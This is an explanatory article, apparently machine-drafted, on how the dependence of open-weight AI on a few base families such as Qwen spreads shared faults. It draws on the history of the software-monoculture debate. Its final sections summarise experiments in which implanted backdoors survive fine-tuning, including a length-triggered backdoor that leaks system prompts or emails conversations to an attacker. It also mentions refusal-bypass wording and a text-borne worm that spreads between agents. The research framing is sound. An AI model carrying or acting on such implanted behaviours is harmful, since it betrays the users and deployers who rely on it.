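# Base-model monoculture and common-mode failure in open-weight AI

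## Base models, their derivatives, and how few bases there are

Base-model monoculture is the dependence of many AI systems on a few sets of published model weights. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine a model's output for a given input, and they are set during training. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, calls models with published weights open-weight. A strictly open-source model would also come with its training data and code, which few developers release.

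Training a capable model from scratch takes a great deal of money and computing power, so most people who want their own open-weight model start from an existing one. A base model is a model that a developer trains from scratch on broad data and whose published weights others adapt. A base family is one developer's line of base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A derivative is a model made from a base model's weights. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models, hosted more than three million of them in late 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report.

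Monoculture is a concern because a fault in a base model can pass to everything built from it. An implanted behaviour, or backdoor, is one that somebody deliberately put into the weights and hid from users, often behind a trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then write code with a security hole. An inherited weakness is a flaw that nobody planted, such as refusals that the same wording can bypass in both a base and its derivatives. Both kinds of fault can lead to a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from one shared cause, as when a flooded basement disables two backup generators. The blast radius of a fault is the share of deployed systems it affects. It depends on how many systems descend from the faulty base and on the inheritance rate, the fraction of those descendants in which the fault still works.

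### How a derivative takes over the weights of its base

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025), a study of who builds on whom at Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, quantised them or merged them. Using the same architecture or code does not count. The distinction matters for security. An architecture is only a model's layout (the number of layers, their width and how they connect). Two developers who train the same architecture separately end up with unrelated weights, so a backdoor in one model has no path through the weights into the other.

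Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to make a derivative. The maker continues training the base on a smaller, specialised set of text, such as medical notes or customer-service chats. If the base has weights W₀, the derivative has weights W₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change made by the new training. Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight, but only in small steps, so Δ is usually small compared with W₀ and most of what the base learned remains. A long run of further training, such as one that teaches the model a new language, moves the weights further. How well an implanted behaviour survives either kind of training has to be tested experimentally.

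Adapters are a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer values and leaves the base unchanged. In the common version, low-rank adaptation, the maker freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA the model adds to W₀ when it runs. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, W₀ holds about 16.8 million values, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the base exactly. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of counts from mid-2026, adapters account for 94,320 of Qwen's 134,553 derivatives, or 70%. For Meta, the table lists 54% of derivatives under fine-tuning and 34% under adapters.

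Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them. The parents must have the same layout, and in practice they nearly always share a base. If each parent is W₀ + Δᵢ, the shared base plus the changes from fine-tuning, then a weighted average is W₀ + Σαᵢ Δᵢ, where the weights αᵢ add up to one. Averaging scales down each parent's changes but keeps all of the base, so a merge of five Qwen derivatives is as much a Qwen model as any of its parents. Merges are common enough that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a paper on predicting a model's performance from its ancestry, treats them as one of the main types in a family of 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B. *hf derivatives monthly* lists zero merges in every row, which must be a gap in the data.

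Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. A weight that took up 16 bits may take up 4, which allows only 16 levels. The software keeps a scale factor s for each block of weights and replaces each weight w with s times the available whole number nearest to w/s, so the rounding error is at most s/2 for any weight within the range. Quantisation involves no retraining. It keeps every weight of the base in approximate form and aims to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

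Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. A student that starts from an existing base model therefore inherits from both the base and the teacher. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by its own reasoning model, R1. The starting weights came from Alibaba, and the style of reasoning came from DeepSeek. A student could inherit a fault from either its base or its teacher, and teachers shared between model families are one reason to doubt that separate families fail independently.

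Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, draws family trees several generations deep. Even the modest tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives below the base. In the Qwen2.5-7B family mapped by *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, the model with the most links was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. A fault introduced during the developer's own tuning can therefore spread widely too, because it would reach every model derived from the tuned version.

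### What a checksum or a signature establishes

Software distributors use checksums and digital signatures to detect tampering, and both work on weight files. A checksum is a short string computed from all the bytes of a file, so changing even one byte changes the string. To sign a file, the publisher applies a private key to its checksum. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of the private key and wasn't altered. A hospital that downloads a Qwen model can use these checks to confirm that nobody swapped the file in transit.

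A matching checksum does not show what a model learned. An implanted behaviour enters during training, before the developer computes the checksum, so a poisoned file still matches. This is true whether the developer planted the behaviour or an outsider slipped poisoned text into the training data unnoticed. With ordinary open-source software, a sceptic can read the source code, or compile it and compare the result with the published program. A weight file has no readable source in that sense, and since few developers publish their training data, outsiders usually cannot repeat the training either.

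A base model's signature also does not cover its derivatives. Full fine-tuning and quantisation change the bytes, so the derivative needs a new signature from its own maker. The maker can vouch for having made the file, but usually knows no more than anyone else about how the base model came to behave as it does.

### How concentrated the derivatives are

The most quoted measure of concentration is the share of new derivatives that start from Chinese bases. Meinhardt and colleagues put it at 63% for September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language model adoption, puts it at 70% for February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Both figures classify derivatives by the origin of the base, so a fine-tune of Qwen made in Brazil counts as Chinese.

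The chart behind the Stanford number uses data from the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for stronger American open models. The 70% figure continues the same series, so the two figures don't corroborate each other. Meinhardt and colleagues also reproduce a chart from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that provides some separate support. It shows derivatives of Chinese bases overtaking those of American ones on Hugging Face in early 2025.

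The denominator also doesn't include every new model on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its page names a parent, the parent is one of about 1,500 language models that they track, and the derivative has had more than five downloads. They leave out re-uploads in formats for running models on personal computers, most of which are quantised copies. This filter is sensible for studying what developers choose to build on, but it removes models that matter for studying exposure to a shared fault, because a quantised copy is about as close to its base as a derivative gets.

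In February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives, Llama for 11% and Gemma for about 10%. Almost the whole Chinese share therefore came from one company's models. DeepSeek is at least as famous, but it publishes a few very large models that not many people can afford to fine-tune, and *hf derivatives monthly* lists only 7,439 derivatives for it, about an eighteenth of Qwen's number.

Later counts are running totals rather than monthly shares. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. The report had Qwen gaining 180 to 210 a day. 凤凰网科技 reported that the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in a company statement quoted in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). CCPIT, the website of China's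 trade-promotion council, repeats that total and also gives the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", so the higher number evidently includes other platforms.

The leading base has changed twice since 2023, but developers have continued to crowd onto one base at a time. According to Lambert and Brand, the French company Mistral peaked at 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 and Llama at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen took the lead. The leader also varies with model size. Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads among models with under 10 billion parameters (weights), and DeepSeek for 47% among those above 250 billion. A phone app and a corporate data centre are therefore likely to depend on different developers.

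### The effective number of families

A plain count of families says little about concentration, since a family with three users would weigh as much as Qwen. The effective number of families corrects for this. If sᵢ is the share of family i, then

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Four families with a quarter each give N = 4. One family with 97% and three with 1% each give N = 1.06, which describes that market better than a count of four. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, and competition economists use its inverse, the sum of squared shares, to measure the concentration of an industry. That sum is also the chance that two derivatives picked at random come from the same family.

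For February 2026, the squares of the three largest shares sum to 0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10² = 0.498. The remaining tenth of derivatives adds at most 0.01, if a single family holds it all, so N is about 2.0. New derivatives were therefore about as concentrated as if two families had split them equally, and two picked at random had about an even chance of sharing a base family.

The same formula works for regions. Lambert and Brand sort bases into three regions by the developer's headquarters. China has 70% and Europe has 4%, which leaves 26% for the United States, so the effective number of regions is 1.8.

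The count by family is the right one for faults that arise inside a laboratory, and the count by country is the right one for causes that act through the state. Both are needed because laboratories with their own staff, data and training runs can still answer to the same government. Poisoned text in Qwen's training data would mainly affect the Qwen family, but a legal order to all Chinese laboratories, or an American ban on all Chinese models, would affect every Chinese family at once.

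In the derivative figures, the two numbers are close because one company supplies nearly all of China's share. Most of the small gap comes from counting Meta, Google and all the smaller American developers as one. Figures on use show a much wider gap. Lambert and Brand report the share of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that each open-model developer handled on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1%, the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%, and Chinese developers together 72.7%. Based on those shares, N is between 3.8 and 5.9 by developer and about 1.7 by region.

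| What the shares measure | Effective number by family or developer | Effective number by region |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| All derivatives to mid-2026 of Qwen, Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek (*hf derivatives monthly*) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 3.8 to 5.9 | about 1.7 |

The middle row covers the five developers that receive most derivatives, according to Lambert and Brand. It probably overstates the diversity of chat models, because Google's total covers 350 different bases, including image and text models from before the chatbot era. Widening the calculation to all twenty organisations in *hf derivatives monthly* raises N to 6.3, but that list mixes language models with image generators and robot controllers, which are not substitutes for one another.

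Counts by organisation can also err in the other direction, by making the field look more varied than the weights are when one developer's popular release is built on another's base. Hugging Face's tags name a model's immediate parent, so under Lambert and Brand's rule a fine-tune of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as a DeepSeek derivative, and therefore as Chinese, although its weights originated at Meta.

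Upload counts omit derivatives that companies build and run privately, and those on other platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope. They also treat an adapter with six downloads the same as a model behind a national service, so they measure what people build on but only loosely reflect what the public uses.

### Products with a traced base

A product's name may not reveal its base model. The Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with part of its funding from a government AI programme called Geniac. The model runs on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The evidence was its configuration file, a small text file that ships with the weights and records the architecture. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a developer could in principle train DeepSeek's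 published design from scratch and ship a near-identical file, though few would pay to do so at that size. Longpre and colleagues give the same reason for excluding shared architectures from their definition. Comparing the weights directly would be a stronger test.

Homeland Security Newswire reports two more models built on Qwen, a Geniac-funded model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja and Singapore's flagship SEA-LION. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* also reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship on Qwen. The attribution for these models rests on press reports that don't describe any examination of the files. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, the developer put the base in the model's name.

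A Japanese or Singaporean label is a poor guide to where a model's weights came from, and an American one may be no better. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese models, though it is a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's August report and warrants some caution. If this is right, a buyer who picks one American, one Japanese and one Singaporean model to spread the risk could end up with three derivatives of the same base.

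## The argument against software monoculture and the replies to it

Security researchers developed the case against software monoculture about twenty years before the current wave of open-weight models. They were writing about Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate at the time had more than 97% of the market. The best-known version of the argument is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the report, but said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

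### From shared flaws to diversified risk

Computers running the same code have the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way into one Windows machine can probably get into most of the others. Geer and colleagues give the example of Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that attacked millions of Windows machines. The worms spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the flaws they exploited.

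The report also claims that Windows had more flaws than its rivals, based on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. By this rule, a system with four to six times as much code would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Nobody counted the flaws, but the case against monoculture doesn't depend on this estimate. In an interview quoted in the news article *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer said that a monoculture of Linux, a free alternative to Windows, would be just as bad.

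In this account, shared flaws threaten society when attacks cascade, with each infected computer attacking others. Suppose an infected machine tries c others before somebody cleans it up, and a share s of all machines has the flaw. It then infects about c × s new machines. The outbreak grows if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. With c = 4, the outbreak grows if more than 25% of machines have the flaw. Geer returned to the subject in 2007 in acmqueue's *The Evolution of Security*, citing a George Mason University simulation in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

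Cascades are also hard to guard against. A government can protect a unique target, such as an airport's flight control system, with money and experts, but it can't do that for hundreds of millions of home and office computers, whose owners mostly know little about security.

Redundancy usually protects against breakdowns, but it doesn't help with a shared flaw. A hospital with a spare server is safe if a disk wears out, because the spare's disk is unlikely to fail on the same day. But if both servers run the same vulnerable software, an attack that reaches both will disable both. Geer and colleagues therefore conclude that the defence has to be diversifying risk by using more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system.

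Geer and colleagues' most specific proposal is that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. They overstate the benefit when they say this would remove the monoculture risk, because half the machines could still fail together, and 50% is above the 40% threshold in the simulation that Geer later cited. Qwen, with 69% of new derivatives, would exceed a similar cap on base-model families. Geer and colleagues also wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems, because users could not leave Windows while their documents and colleagues depended on it.

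### Why popular products draw more attacks

*Monoculture* (2004), a short essay on the blog Freedom to Tinker, recasts the argument in economic terms. Attackers prefer a common product because a successful attack reaches more victims, and infections spread faster because more of the machines they reach are vulnerable. The essay calls the resulting extra risk of attack the monoculture penalty.

Such a penalty could limit monoculture by pushing cautious buyers towards rarer products. But buyers also want compatibility, which pushes them towards the popular product, and they consider only their own share of the penalty, not the increase in everyone else's. A firm that installs Windows makes it a slightly more rewarding target for attackers, which raises the risk for other Windows users. The market can therefore produce more monoculture than users would choose together. The essay does not claim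 that it always will, because the benefits of compatibility might outweigh the security risks.

A human attacker picks a target, while a crop fungus lands on whatever plant is nearby. The case for diversity could therefore be stronger in computing than in biology, according to a column in Communications of the ACM.

Critics used the same premise to argue that switching would be futile. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a new virus, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three such systems for personal computers. He also argued that if many firms moved to one of the alternatives, attackers would follow. He called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". It is plausible that attackers would follow, but a split market would still limit the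 damage from each attack. If Windows and Linux each had half the market and attackers targeted both, each successful attack would reach only half the machines.

### What the critics said about cost and real differences

*Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (Aucsmith, 2003) questions what it means for computers to run "essentially the same software", given the many versions and configurations of Windows, and what counts as a cascading failure. Dave Aucsmith also objected to the cost of using several platforms, in an argument that a magazine printed alongside Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003). He argued that firms standardise on one platform to save on procurement, operation and maintenance, and that a firm with several platforms has to build its own applications for each. He pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds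 one of them.

The airline example works for a single company but less well for a whole economy. If every airline in the world flew the same aircraft, one design defect could ground all of them, and no airline would have much reason to prevent this by buying a less convenient plane. Geer also argued that monocultures have hidden costs. Farmers who grow a single crop need more and more fertiliser and pesticide, and he thought the labour of system administrators was the equivalent for computers.

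Some of the best criticism came from Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monoculture was dangerous but found three flaws in the original analysis.

He began by arguing that computers running the same software still differ in ways that protect some of them from attack, unlike a field of genetically identical potatoes. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines, at most 1% of the more than one billion it might have reached. Among the rest, some had current antivirus software, some sat behind firewalls, and others had different settings or updates.

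Diversity also requires more expertise. A firm that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who know both. Some knowledge overlaps, so this would not double the cost, but Schneier thought one system secured by experts would be far safer than two looked after by people who know each less well.

His last objection was that two or three varieties add little protection. South American potato farmers grow hundreds of varieties, whereas a buyer of computers or network equipment has only a few choices. Worse, a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a different system gives attackers another way in.

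How strong this objection is depends on what one is trying to prevent. Suppose each of two operating systems has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, and the chances are independent. A company that uses both has a 19% chance that at least one is vulnerable, compared with 10% if it used only one, and a 1% chance that both are. Using both therefore nearly doubles the risk for a company that a single break-in would ruin, but cuts the risk of a shutdown by a factor of ten for a company that can keep working with half its computers. The 2003 report was mainly about the survival of a society's infrastructure, for which the chance that both systems are vulnerable is more relevant.

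Geer's acmqueue article describes a similar pattern in honeybees. A queen mates with about twelve males, which gives her colony a mix of genes. In an experiment he cites, mixed colonies caught diseases as often as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived. The experiment provides little direct evidence about computers, but it shows that diversity can limit the damage from an infection without making infection rarer.

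The 1% figure holds only if flaws are independent and the attacker doesn't adapt. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, Cowan (2003) warned that security differs from fault tolerance because an intelligent attacker can work on one system and then the other, whereas random faults seldom strike two different systems at once. He estimated that breaking two different systems takes only about twice the effort of breaking one, and that running both also costs the defender about twice as much.

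### Three kinds of attack

In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Schneier) of Cornell University held a workshop on the security risks. Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) presents their findings, which distinguish three kinds of attack that a monoculture affects differently.

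Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a computer is set up, such as a careless software installation. A monoculture helps prevent these mistakes because a few experts can design one secure configuration and apply it everywhere. In a varied network, someone will almost certainly set up at least one machine badly.

Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, as Slammer and Nimda did. A monoculture makes these attacks worse for the reasons Geer and colleagues gave.

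In a trust attack, an intruder takes over one computer and uses it to reach others that trust it. This works because computers inside an organisation's network usually accept requests from each other more readily than from outsiders. Diversity makes such attacks easier, because the intruder can choose among machines with different weaknesses. The workshop's remedy was to make machines trust each other less.

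Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture. They believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind because they were the easiest, though the participants had no data on how common each kind was. They also expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once configuration attacks became harder, so they made their advice conditional on the Air Force adding automated diversity.

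Automated diversity means making copies of the same program differ in details that attackers rely on but users never notice. The main example is address-space randomisation. Many attacks that exploit memory errors make a program jump to code at a known location. With randomisation, the operating system loads that code at a different location on each machine, so the attacker has to guess. If there are 256 possible locations, a guess has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Windows Vista randomised the operating system in this way but Windows XP did not, and the workshop urged the Air Force to move quickly from XP to Vista.

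Automated diversity works only with some probability, and it turns many break-ins into crashes, which is a poor result for a military system that has to stay running. Data left after a crash might also reveal the secret layout to the attacker. Automated diversity doesn't help when the flaw is in what a program is meant to do, as with an email standard that lets messages run code. Even so, Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. This combination keeps the single well-tested configuration and varies only the layout that attackers need to know.

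### A common-mode failure without an attacker

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's Falcon software works deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, and the company sends it new detection rules several times a day. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and corrected it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

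CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One part expected a type of rule to use 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed from February until July because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. A new rule on 19 July required Falcon to read that input, so it tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

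Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far larger than that percentage suggests. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) counted more than 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones in the United States alone, and also noted cancelled surgery. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from GAO, the US government's audit office, describes the event as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the Windows installations of Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, back online.

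The outage supports the premise about redundancy. A backup server running Windows and Falcon would have been exposed to the same update as the main one, while a backup running Linux or macOS would have kept working because those systems don't use the faulty file. The outage also shows that a common-mode failure can happen without an attacker or a cascade. The supplier sent the faulty update directly to its customers through a channel they trusted, and no computer infected another.

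The case against Windows itself is weaker. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* blames monoculture and notes that Windows runs on about 73% of desktop computers. But more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, so Windows' market share can't have determined the size of the outage. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) points to the wide adoption of Microsoft and CrowdStrike products together, which fits the facts better. The organisations that matter here are those that used both, including airlines, hospitals and emergency services. Simple counts of systems can miss who depends on them, as upload counts of model derivatives do.

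CrowdStrike's main remedy for the spread of faulty updates was staged release. It now sends a new rule to a small group of machines, watches for crashes and then gradually widens the release. Customers can also choose when to accept updates. These measures limit a common-mode failure without requiring a second supplier, because machines no longer all change at once.

### Which premises hold for model weights

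The cascade premise fails in its original form. A weight file doesn't copy itself to other computers, and a faulty Qwen derivative in one company can't infect a Llama derivative in another. A fault spreads only when people download a model, fine-tune it, merge it or train another model on its outputs. The formula c × s for a worm's growth therefore doesn't apply, and there is no reason to expect a sudden jump in risk at 40% or any other share. A fault in a base model can reach more systems if the model has more descendants.

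AI agents, models that can take actions such as reading and sending email, may be an exception. A malicious message could instruct an agent to forward it to other people, whose agents would then do the same. This worm would be in the text rather than the weights, but it would spread best if most agents ran models vulnerable to the same wording. In that case, the argument about cascades would apply again.

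Flaws are harder to repair in model weights than in ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines, as CrowdStrike did by adding a check on the length of its list. A model's behaviour usually depends on many weights, and nobody can identify which ones to correct. The developer can train the model further and publish a new version, but cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded. The maker of each derivative would also have to repeat their work on the corrected base or find another fix.

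Software has a milder version of this problem. When Slammer struck, the patch was already six months old, but many users had not installed it. A flaw in model weights may have no patch, and old copies can stay in use as long as someone finds them useful. But slow turnover also protects against a sudden outage like CrowdStrike's. Most people who run their own open-weight models decide when to change the file, so a bad new release does not reach everyone within 78 minutes.

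The premise about redundancy applies almost unchanged to AI models. Two copies of the same weights have the same faults, so a second copy helps if a machine breaks but not if the model is wrong. A model that checks another could share its faults too if both derive from the same base model. For example, a company might use one Qwen derivative to write code and another to review it. If both inherited a behaviour of ignoring a certain security hole, the reviewer would approve code that contained it.

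The economic argument seems to apply to open-weight models too. An attacker looking for wording that bypasses a model's refusals can download the most popular base, experiment on it in private, and then try the results on its derivatives. A start-up that picks Qwen for its good tools and many tutorials slightly increases the reward for such work. But popularity also attracts researchers who look for flaws, and Schneier's point about concentrating expertise could apply to them. Only evidence can settle how attackers and defenders divide their effort between base families.

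The three classes of attack have rough equivalents among models. A configuration attack might exploit an assistant whose owner gave it access to files it did not need. A widely used base model with well-tested instructions would help prevent this, as a common, well-tested configuration would on desktop computers. A technology attack might exploit a weakness inherited from the base model, for example by using wording that defeats the refusals of many Qwen derivatives. A monoculture makes this kind of attack more damaging.

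A behaviour implanted by the publisher is closest to a trust attack, since it exploits users' trust in the company that made the weights. The SolarWinds break-in of 2020 exploited trust in a similar way. According to Prospect, Russian hackers got into tens of thousands of sensitive computers through a fake update to a trusted system. But Birman and Schneider were writing about machines that trust each other inside one network, so their finding that diversity makes trust attacks easier does not extend to every implant. It would apply if a company linked models from three publishers so that each acted on the others' outputs, because any one of the publishers could then cause harm throughout the system. If three companies each used a different publisher's model and had no such links, an implant in one model would not affect the other two companies.

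Address-space randomisation has no direct equivalent as a defence against implanted behaviour in a model. It works because the attack depends on details of memory layout that don't matter to the program's users, so changing them defeats the attack without affecting the program's function. A backdoor in a model is part of the function that the weights compute. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the file but leaves every answer the same, including the harmful ones. Any automated diversity for models would have to change their behaviour as well as their layout.

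Diversifying across base-model families protects users only if the families fail at different times and for different reasons, which experiments can test. This assumption is doubtful even for ordinary software. Researchers have tested it there through N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Model developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's outputs, so their models have more ways to share a fault.

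The other uncertain premise is that systems from the same source share the same flaws. Geer and colleagues could take this premise for granted most easily. It is true of exact copies of a weight file, but Aucsmith's doubt about "essentially the same software" applies more strongly to derivatives, because fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the flaw, whereas adding a firewall or changing a setting leaves the Windows code as it was. If a hospital fine-tunes a Qwen model on medical notes, a backdoor from the base model may persist, weaken or disappear.

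## What a derivative inherits from its base

The harm from an implanted behaviour depends on how often it still works after other people have adapted the base model. If ordinary fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives would matter little for this kind of fault. Researchers usually test whether a backdoor survives by implanting one in a small model, fine-tuning the model as a customer might, and checking whether the trigger still works.

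### Why fine-tuning can leave a behaviour in place

Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to a base model's weights, and those changes depend only on the examples in the new training data. Suppose a base model has a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase, and a hospital fine-tunes that model on medical notes. The notes almost never contain the phrase, so the training rarely corrects the model's response to it.

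Whether training on the medical notes weakens the backdoor depends on how two gradients align. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss (its error) on the medical notes, and h the gradient of its loss on prompts with the trigger, where a low loss means that the backdoor works. One training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, so it changes the backdoor's loss by about −η g·h. If the gradients are unrelated, g·h is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. If they point in opposite directions, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point the same way, the loss falls and the backdoor gets stronger.

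Even if each fine-tuning step weakens a backdoor only slightly, the effect can add up over thousands of steps. Models often lose skills that the new data doesn't exercise, as when a model fine-tuned only on mathematics gets worse at French, and they can lose a backdoor in the same way. If the trigger is absent from the training data, fine-tuning doesn't target the backdoor directly, but it doesn't reinforce it either.

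*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made the persistence of backdoors a prominent question by reporting some that survived safety training, which developers do before release. More recent experiments test what happens when users fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which is closer to how derivatives are made.

### Experiments on implanted behaviours

The most detailed test of repeated fine-tuning is in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* by Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), first released in December 2025. They used three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model learned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and, in most cases, to give a canned refusal when a trigger appeared.

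The models then went through two rounds of fine-tuning. The first, a clean-up round, used film-review sentences without the trigger, which is a hard test for a backdoor because it retrains the task that the backdoor interferes with. The second used programming and school mathematics, mixed with some film-review data so that the models would not forget the original task. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that produced the implanted response at release and after each round.

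| Implant | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 100 → 70 → below 30 | 87 → 4 → 2 | 46 → 0 → 0 |
| Trigger tuned to work well at release | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 77 → 29 | 100 → 4 → 17 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 → 51 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 53 → 54 → 52 |
| Implant designed to survive | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Backdoor survival ranged from none to complete, depending on the type of implant. A simple backdoor mostly disappeared, while one designed to last hardly weakened. The row for direct edits is difficult to interpret because that implant followed an older set-up and did not use the canned refusal. If it targeted one of the two sentiment labels, an unmodified model would also give that label about half the time, so a steady 50% may not show a working backdoor.

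The near-perfect survival in the last row depended partly on the film-review data in the second round. When Cui and colleagues left these data out for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and the model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but left the model poor at programming. The steps users take to keep a base's useful abilities can therefore keep the backdoor too.

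In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input, rather than a strange word, to trigger a backdoor. When the input passed a set length, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives a model before customers use it. At release, this worked every time on inputs a few tokens over the threshold. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, a task unrelated to system prompts, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

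The new owner would have had little reason for suspicion, because the fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base. However, this was a single test with one follow-up task. Training data also rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, but here the trigger was length, and some ordinary news articles are long enough to set it off. Those articles would have taught the model to answer normally, which may be why the backdoor lost more than half its strength.

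A derivative that inherited a length-triggered backdoor could fail without an attacker ever contacting it. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations with a backdoored model that could send emails. In conversations of 700 tokens or more, the model tried to email the conversation's contents to an attacker in 75% of trials, though nobody had typed anything unusual.

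### One base, nine tasks

A base model's developer does not know what its users will build, so some implants are designed to work whatever the later task. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mainly tested a defence against such implants, but they also measured what happened without one. They put three implants into BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it for nine tasks. One implant came from a method called NeuBA and two from another called POR.

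The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning. An odd word in the input can also change an unmodified classifier's answer, so these rates need a clean model for comparison.

| Task after fine-tuning | Clean model | NeuBA | POR, version 1 | POR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, two grades (SST-2) | 8 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 9 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
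| Offensive language (OLID) | 31 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter posts | 7 | 27 | 98 | 100 |
| Spam in Enron emails | less than 1 | 31 | 59 | 35 |
| Spam on a linguistics mailing list | 4 | 41 | 98 | 98 |
| Film-review sentences, five grades (SST-5) | 25 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| News topics (AG News) | 6 | 35 | 78 | 91 |
| Yelp reviews | 12 | 24 | 80 | 95 |

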